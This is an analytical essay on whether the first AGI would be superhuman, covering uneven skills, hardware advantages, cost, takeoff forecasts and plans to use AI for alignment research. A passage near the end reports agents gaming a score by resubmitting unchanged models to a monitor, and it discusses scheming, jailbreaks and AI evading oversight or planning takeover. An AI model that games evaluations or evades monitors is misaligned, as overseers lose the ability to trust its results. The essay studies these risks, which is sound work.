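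A fast system can sometimes make up for poor reliability by trying repeatedly. If it succeeds half the time, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. But someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt. A test suite can do this for many programs, but the agents in the research study could not fix their papers even with accurate reviews.

### The case for specialists

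Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, object to the goal of a single system that is good at everything. They argue that any system has limited resources, so one that devotes them to a few tasks will do better at those tasks than one that spreads them over many. They cite AlphaFold as a successful example of concentrating on one problem. Tasks can also interfere with one another in training, as they did in Mohsenvand's small model.

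They think human intelligence is specialised too, as LeCun does in the passage Yampolskiy quotes, and that people seem general only because they rarely notice the tasks they are bad at. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

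The argument from limited resources is sound for two systems of the same size, but it does not show that a general system must perform worse than a smaller specialist. A system with 100 times a specialist's resources could divide them equally among ten tasks and still have ten times the specialist's resources for each. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system might match a specialist by containing specialised parts and sending each problem to the right one.

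More importantly, Goldfeder and colleagues compare general machines with specialised ones, whereas premise 5 compares a machine with people. A general system can be worse than a specialised program and still beat every person, as with arithmetic. Specialisation may therefore reduce the first AGI's surplus without removing it. Nor do Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI to stay at the human level. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot.

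Their argument is stronger as a forecast about products. If specialist systems are cheaper or better, developers may build many of them and connect them. The connected system would need to choose which specialist to use and combine their answers, and this coordination could become its weakest part.

### Bottlenecks under the two thresholds

Whether a bottleneck can make the first AGI subhuman depends on what counts as AGI. In the 100-day project, a machine that meets the all-skills threshold needs at most the 20 days a person needs to choose the question and interpret the results. It does the rest of the work at least as fast as a person too, so it finishes within 100 days, and sooner if it is faster at any part. A bottleneck can therefore reduce its advantage over the person but cannot make it slower overall.

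Meeting the competitive threshold does not guarantee that a machine is superhuman overall. A machine could qualify because it is 1,000 times faster than a person at programming and experiments, yet need 200 days to find a good research question. If a person could finish the whole project in 100 days, the machine would take about twice as long. If it never found a good question, its speed would not help.

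The research agents and KataGo are uneven in this way. They are good evidence that many superhuman skills do not make a system superhuman overall, which supports Kelly. It would follow that a system with no skill below the human level would fail in the same way only if the list of skills left something out, such as resistance to an opponent's tricks or the ability to combine other skills.

Even a complete list does not fully support premise 5. If a task depends entirely on the weakest skill, a machine whose last skill has only just reached the human level will do that task only as well as the person it has to match. So if the threshold for AGI is that every skill reaches a typical adult's level, the first AGI could be superhuman at mathematics but no better than an ordinary adult at a job that depended on the last skill it acquired.

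## Would the first AGI be faster, cheaper and easier to copy than a person?

Even if the first AGI only matched a typical adult at every skill, some writers would still expect it to be superhuman, because a program can run on faster hardware, hold more in memory and exist in many copies. Sotala (2012) catalogued these advantages in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Kurzweil relied on one such advantage, the sharing of learned skills, when he predicted that machines would far surpass people.

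Whether the first AGI would have these advantages depends on how much computing hardware one copy needs and what that hardware costs.

### Speed

Bostrom notes that neurons operate at a peak of about 200 cycles per second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a machine could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

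Clock speed alone doesn't support that inference. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, point out that the brain has no central clock and does far more things at once than a processor does. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations per second. A 2 GHz processor doing one operation per cycle would need 50 million seconds, more than a year and a half, to match one second of such a brain's activity. On a lower estimate they also cite, 10^14 operations per second, it would need about 14 hours.

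Comparing clock speeds settles little. The processor that seemed ten million times faster than a brain is between 50,000 and 50 million times slower when measured by total operations. Neither of these figures predicts how fast an AGI would think, because real chips do many operations per cycle and data centres connect thousands of chips.

By Amdahl's law, adding processors speeds up only the work that a machine can divide among them. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last takes as long on a thousand processors as on one. Sotala concludes that a machine with vastly more computing power than a brain might be only modestly faster. It could use the extra power to pursue more lines of thought at once. Even a modest gain in speed would add up, since a mind that ran 10% faster than an equally skilled rival would gain more than a month every year.

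Current systems can already do some expert work quickly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. A system has to write its solution in the formal language Lean. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours of working time and proved another in 16. Erdős died in 1996, so both problems had been open for decades, partly because few people had worked on them.

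In another example, one engineer working with AI agents took 11 days to port Bun, which runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. A port is easier than a new design in one respect, because the existing program shows what the new one has to do.

### Memory

Computers can easily match most estimates of a brain's storage capacity. If each of its roughly 10^14 synapses held one bit, the total would be about 12.5 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution that nobody knows exactly how synapses encode information, and that some hold more than one bit.

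Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is a tighter limit, at about seven items. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people imagining how a situation will develop usually handle about three causes and six steps. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables, so an AI with a larger working memory might foresee consequences that people miss.

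But someone who simulated a brain on a computer could not enlarge its working memory by installing more RAM, because human working memory is not the same thing as RAM. Sotala mentions a hypothesis that people differ in working memory partly because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, working memory depends on software as well as hardware. Similarly, a longer context window gives a language model more text to consult, but the model still has to find the relevant parts.

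A machine might also pay attention to several things at once. Sotala's example is forecasting. In a tournament on world events, researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where a perfect forecast scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Teams that shared information scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than individuals with similar training in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better in the second. Each team member had to read much of the same material and explain any findings in writing. An AI could instead start a separate process for each part of a question and have them all share one memory.

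Teamwork improved the forecasts by a fairly small amount. The gap between the best individual forecasters and the rest was larger: at the end of the first year, the best scored 0.25 and the rest 0.37. Parallel attention would therefore help an AI of human quality, but this evidence doesn't suggest that it would greatly improve the AI's judgement.

### Copying

A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work. By contrast, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast, exact copying as one of the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available".

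That condition can matter a great deal. In 2012, Sotala estimated how many copies of a digital mind could run on a network of hijacked personal computers. He assumed about 350,000 machines, the size of the largest such network researchers had reported, each a hundred times as powerful as the computers of the day. The network could run 12,000 copies if each needed 10^13 operations per second, but only one if each needed 10^17, Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

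The developer of the first AGI could probably run more than one copy of it, because training a large model usually takes far more computing power than running it, and the computers that trained the system could then run it. This argument is weaker if the system reaches human level only by using an enormous amount of computation on each task. In that case, a data centre that could run a million copies of an ordinary chatbot might support only a few copies of the AGI.

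Copies also have the same blind spots. Ten copies of one engineer would tend to overlook the same faults in a design, whereas ten engineers with different training may notice different ones. The trick that beat KataGo would work against every copy of it. A vote among copies does not correct a mistake they all make.

Epoch AI's attempts at the Erdős problems outside the official test show the limits of repetition. It ran the same version of Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different agent setups. On five of the problems, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded, but none of the 172 attempts on the rest produced a solution.

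Much of that difference is due to the difficulty of the problems, which would also defeat many copies of a brilliant mathematician. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed to solve at least 12 of those 17 in all of Epoch AI's attempts. The people or systems that solved them may have used far more computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Astra's failure came from shared blind spots.

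### Sharing learned skills

Copying becomes more valuable if the copies can learn. Sotala notes that a person can study only one game of chess or Go at a time, while an AI system can study a vast number in parallel and learn from all of them. This works well for games because a computer can simulate them perfectly. To learn how people behave, a system needs outside information, because a simulation based on its own beliefs cannot reveal that those beliefs are wrong. Sotala thinks the enormous record of online conversations could supply much of this information. That is plausible for common situations, but the record contains little about matters such as how a particular company makes decisions.

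Current language models do not share experience in this way, because they do not retain it. Astra solved one Erdős problem, number 74, in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each time. A mathematician who had solved it once would remember the answer, but Astra could have reused its answer only if someone had supplied it. Epoch AI had no reason to do so, because it wanted to know how much results vary between attempts.

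Continual learning, one of the unsolved problems Hassabis had listed, was still unsolved in late 2026. Epoch AI reported that, as of 29 October, no model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. Developers still update a model mainly by retraining it or giving it documents to read.

Agents can share some of what they learn by writing it down. If one agent discovers that a test fails because of a faulty setting, every other agent can read its note. Notes work for facts and instructions but not for skills that are hard to put into words. A person does not become good at chess by reading another player's notes, and a language model has a similar difficulty.

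Under the all-skills threshold, the first AGI would have to learn from experience as well as people do, so its developers would already have solved this problem. They would then need a way to combine what its copies learn separately. Suppose one copy learns French while another learns chemistry. Copying the first over the second would transfer the French but erase the chemistry. To keep both, developers would have to merge two sets of changes to the same parameters without either damaging the other. Developers can already merge some models, but training a network in one skill can harm its others, so merging what thousands of copies have learned may be much harder than making the copies.

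### Human level at any price

Grace makes the main objection to the hardware argument. She distinguishes a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost from one that does so at the same cost as a human, and thinks the first could plausibly arrive years before the second. She writes that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate terms for them.

If she is right, the first AGI could be slow, expensive and rare. Suppose one copy costs $10 million a year to run. A company with $1 billion could run 100 copies for a year, which is fewer than the number of people who work in a large university department. For most jobs, it would be cheaper to hire a person. The system would still be an AGI, and it might be superhuman at many tasks because of its uneven skills, but it would have no advantage in cost or numbers.

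AI Impacts notes that each meaning matters for different questions. Whether an AI might acquire resources illegally or cause destruction depends on what it can do regardless of cost. Its effects on employment and economic growth depend on whether it is as cheap as a human worker.

AI Impacts also says that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which is a reason to expect a short delay. But it warns that some do cost more, and that an early system might also be much slower than a person. It concludes that nobody can say with much confidence how long the delay would be.

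### Comparing an AI's cost with a wage

The Erdős problems let us compare the cost of AI and human labor for one kind of skilled work. Epoch AI capped each attempt at $300 of computing, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Astra's disproof of problem 74 in the official test cost $218. That would pay a mathematician earning $60 an hour for about three and a half hours, which is almost certainly not enough time to settle a significant open problem.

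But Astra failed at 66 of the 68 problems, and those attempts cost money too. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p

If an attempt costs $300 and 2 in 68 succeed, each success costs about $10,000. Including its additional attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or more than $44,000 each.

| What the cost includes | Cost per solution | Hours of a mathematician's time at $60 an hour |
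|---|---|---|
| The successful attempt at problem 74 only | $218 | 3.6 |
| All 68 attempts in the official test | About $10,000 | About 170 |
| All attempts, including those with larger budgets | Over $44,000 | Over 730 |

Even $10,000 may be a good price, since it pays for about four weeks of a mathematician's time. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and a mathematician could easily spend more than four weeks on one and fail. The Lean requirement also makes the work harder for the AI. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

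A computer can reject a wrong Lean proof, so the 66 failures took up no expert's time. Five hours of checking by a mathematician would add another $300 per attempt and double the cost of a solution to about $20,000. For work such as legal advice, where no program can check the answer, checking could cost more than the AI.

The comparison applies only to problems Astra can solve. For most of the 68 problems, Epoch AI found no price at which Astra would solve them, so an employer who needed a particular one solved could not rely on buying more attempts.

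### Prices are falling and rising

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each model on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

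They measured the cost of completing a whole test because the price of a token can be misleading. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model uses three times as many to answer a question, the answer costs about a third as much as before, not a tenth. Some earlier estimates, based on token prices, had put the annual fall as high as a thousandfold.

Better algorithms contributed more to the fall in price than better hardware did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that hardware cut the price of reaching a given score by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and algorithms by a factor of about three. The estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for graduate-level science questions. Competition between companies probably accounts for some of the rest of the fall.

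Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to 18-fold each year, as developers made models larger and had them reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per test. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of ARC Prize's test.

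The two trends are compatible because the price is falling for work that AI can already do and rising for work that has only just become possible. The first AGI would belong to the second group when it arrives, which supports Grace's objection. After that, the price of the same abilities would fall.

If the first AGI costs N times a person's wage and that cost falls by a factor of r each year, the cost will equal the wage after log N / log r years.

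| Annual fall in price | Years to match a wage, starting at 1,000 times the wage | Starting at 100,000 times the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 5 |
| 5 times | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 1.3 times (hardware alone) | 26 | 44 |

The period of expensive AGI would therefore last a few years if recent trends continued, and decades if only hardware improved. The shorter period seems more likely, partly because prices have fallen fastest for the strongest performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of scoring in the highest range on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, against 1.7-fold for the lowest range. But their data cover less than two years and only tests with definite answers, and nobody knows whether the cost of doing all of a person's work would fall at the same rate.

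The first AGI's running cost also depends on how much developers are willing to pay. If more computation per task lets a system qualify as AGI sooner, a company eager to be first may announce one that costs far more than the people it matches. A company that waited for a cheaper system would reach AGI later but could afford to run many copies.

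## What does the argument imply for takeoff forecasts and safety plans?

Many forecasts and safety plans assume a stage at which AI is roughly as capable as people. Forecasters treat it as the start of "takeoff", the transition to far more capable AI. Some safety researchers hope AI can help with their work during this stage, while people can still check the results. If the first AGI were already superhuman, there might be no such stage.

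### Humanville Station

Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, gave the best-known picture of AI development without a human stage. In Amara's transcript, he imagines AI taking many years of work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of a "village idiot". A few moments later, it is beyond Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist. Bostrom compares this progress to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station" and will probably "swoosh right by".

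Bostrom's image depends on AI crossing the range of human ability quickly, as Yudkowsky assumed it would. AI did not cross that range quickly in chess, draughts or Go.

The argument from uneven skills removes the human stage in a different way. Computers passed human level at arithmetic in the middle of the last century but have yet to reach it at learning from experience. When skills advance this unevenly, they are never all at human level at the same time, even if progress is slow, so a slow takeoff can still have no human-level stage.

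### How the definition changes the length of takeoff

Yampolskiy draws the opposite conclusion, that the takeoff debate "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", because he equates AGI with superintelligence. He adds that this implies tighter limits on people's ability to control AI and "a more immediate faceoff" with it.

The earlier example of five skills can test this. Each skill doubles every two years, and the slowest reaches a typical adult's level in year 10. Suppose the best people are four times as good as a typical adult at every skill, and a superintelligence must be twice as good as the best people at all of them. The slowest skill then has to reach eight times the typical adult's level. That takes three more doublings, or six years, so superintelligence arrives in year 16.

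| What people call AGI | AGI arrives | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Skills average the typical adult's level | About year 3 | 13 years |
| The median skill reaches that level | Year 4 | 12 years |
| Every skill reaches that level | Year 10 | 6 years |
| Every skill matches the best people | Year 14 | 2 years |
| Superintelligence itself | Year 16 | None |

The same machines appear on the same dates in every row. Yampolskiy's definition reduces takeoff time to zero by placing the arrival of AGI at the end of a long period of partly superhuman systems. The confrontation he fears comes no sooner than under any other definition, so people have just as long to prepare for it.

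A definition can still affect events if people act on it. A government that waits for "AGI" before regulating would have 13 years under the first definition and none under the last.

The real disagreement about takeoff is over how long it takes to get from one fixed milestone to another. If AI systems start doing AI research, as in an intelligence explosion, the doubling time might fall from two years to two months. Superintelligence would then arrive earlier in every row.

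### What forecasters are predicting

The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions about AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and the harder one drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the harder question's criteria, which require, among other things, that a single system reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can exchange text, images and audio with it. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median forecast of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

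Whether superintelligence comes before or after AGI can depend on which of these two starting points is used. In February 2025, the Metaculus medians were October 2027 for weak AGI, 42 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, and July 2032 for the first general system. Adding 42 months to October 2027 puts superintelligence in April 2031, 15 months before the first general system. These medians come from separate questions, which different people may have answered, so they need not be consistent. But anyone who quotes a takeoff length from such figures has to say which AGI it starts from.

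The weak question's median has also moved later, from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026, although AI improved a great deal in between. One possible reason is that AI must meet even the hardest requirement on the list. A trader quoted on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because one unified system would have to meet every requirement, including one about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, gave a similar explanation in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), saying that many people had lengthened their forecasts over the past year as they realised how uneven AI performance is.

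The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts a sequence of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier and clarified that they assume progress goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

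The later post includes a simple way to estimate the first date. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programming at the leading companies. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until u reaches some target U is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. On those estimates, reaching the target takes about 21 months, which is spring 2028 counting from mid-2026.

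Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about takeoff, and not just over definitions, since they use the same start and end points. On Kokotajlo's assumptions, getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes one year. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported that changing one assumption to his own value lengthens this to 1.75 years. That assumption is how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

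More demanding definitions give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. The experts gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task.

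| Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | June 2026 | 2047 or 2050 |

Part of this spread comes from who answered, since Kokotajlo expects faster progress than most experts do. Answers from a single group show the effect of the question more clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, 20 years before AGI. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so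 the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that wording strongly affects these forecasts even when the definitions nearly agree.

### Using AI to do alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it do most of the remaining work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

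The plan requires an AI that is good enough to do the research but weak enough for people to check and control. Uneven skills make such an AI harder to build. If research judgement is among the last skills to reach human level, a system that reaches that level may already be far better than people at programming, hacking or persuasion.

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on an early test of the idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The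 agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems in August. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it and submitted its code to a monitoring model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about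 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

The researchers measured the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed on each of three to five tests, then took the geometric mean as its score. This rewards methods that improve results on every test. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

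According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people made proposals, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because they could test and revise their ideas, while the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of the agents' lead depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the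 human proposals 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures and that they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

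### Does the plan need a human-level researcher?

These results suggest that AI can be useful for alignment research without matching a human researcher. Claude Opus 4.8 beat 28 specialists in this contest, but when the same model ran the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' two research papers were clear rejections. Improving a score takes many quick attempts, which suits an AI, whereas open-ended research depends on knowing when to abandon a line of work.

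Chen and colleagues apply their conclusion only to failures that people already know how to measure. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed the title to restrict the claim to "well-characterized" failures. For rare or new failures, the agents have no test to improve on. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix would take much longer than 30 minutes. People could also miss an AI's mistakes when they have to judge the research themselves.

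The monitor also detected the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable system might hide its cheating better.

One response is to use AI first on the parts of alignment research that people can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that AI could do a lot of experimental work on ways to oversee AI and to detect scheming, in which a system hides its real aims from its developers. Better oversight would then make it safer to give AI the harder parts. The plan would not need AI to be at the human level in everything, but AI would have to help improve the tools for checking it before it becomes too good at evading them.

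AI may already be catching up with humans in research judgement on tasks where people can check the answers. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on such tasks. That would make AI more useful, but it would also leave less time to prepare for systems whose work is hard to check.

### Holding an AGI to human limits

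If a merely human-level machine will not appear by itself, developers could try to build one deliberately. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limiting an AGI's hardware and adding some human weaknesses to its software. The idea has precedents. Alan Turing expected a machine imitating a person to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and game designers make computer opponents miss their first shot so that players have time to react.

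They propose that an AGI have no more than 10 gigabytes of storage, because the text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12. Its short-term memory should point to only two or three items at a time, and it should take longer over harder choices, as people do. Under Hick's law, a finding from psychology, decision time rises with the information in a choice, which is one bit for two equally likely options and three bits for eight.

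They would also give the AGI human biases, such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take. They hope this bias would make the AGI fail at planning a takeover. It would also make the AGI worse at planning anything else, and they acknowledge that some biases could lead to irrational behaviour.

The storage limit fits current AI badly. A language model typically needs two bytes per parameter, so 10 gigabytes would hold about five billion parameters. One of the open models that Anthropic's agents worked on has 72 billion. A model that did fit could still know far more facts than any person, because training compresses the text the model reads. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that a machine with limited hardware could still think better than people, and that perhaps no system could remain generally intelligent under such tight limits.

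An even bigger problem is that competitors need not follow the same rules. Trazzi and Yampolskiy count more than 45 companies working on AGI in 2017 but do not list competition among their proposal's limitations. A company that slowed its system to human speed would lose much of what customers pay for, and a rival could sell the same abilities without the delay. Anyone who stole the system could also remove limits imposed by the surrounding software. A developer might still use such limits temporarily during internal testing, when no customers are waiting.

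Limits for everyone would require an agreement or a law. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the second of two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to set out what he thought AI legislation should include, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*. Pacing differs from artificial stupidity because it slows the development of new systems without limiting any of them to human ability.

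### Watching particular capabilities

If AI passes the human level at different times in different skills, "human-level" is a poor warning sign. Planners could instead name the capabilities that matter and watch for each one, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends. Examples are speeding up AI research, breaking into well-defended computers and doing most paid work. Each may arrive at a different time and call for a different response.

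A weakness is reassuring only if the danger depends on the missing skill. An AI that could not comfort a grieving person might still be able to shut down a power grid. Yampolskiy similarly writes that AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough. Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI, said in HotNews.ro's report that the term AGI made sense when AI systems only played games such as chess and Go. He thinks it means less now that systems are fairly general.

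Tests should measure the result, not the skills a person would use to get it. Chess programs beat grandmasters without matching their judgement, so someone waiting for human-like judgement would have missed when the programs became the stronger players. Similarly, an AI that cannot yet recognise a good idea might still speed up research by trying a thousand mediocre ones.

A named capability is more useful than an overall benchmark index or a label such as AGI for specifying when a forecast or safety rule applies. But any list of capabilities can leave out something important, and because benchmark scores share a general factor, an overall index still gives some warning about abilities nobody has tested. Short labels also help in public debate.

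Even named capabilities can be hard to measure. The AI Futures Project used to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive from the length of the tasks AI can complete, but it was unclear what length would be enough. The project now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programming, but estimates of that differ widely. A study by METR found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of about four times in an April 2026 survey, but may have overestimated it. Better experiments could narrow that range, but they can't show which definition of "human-level" is right.
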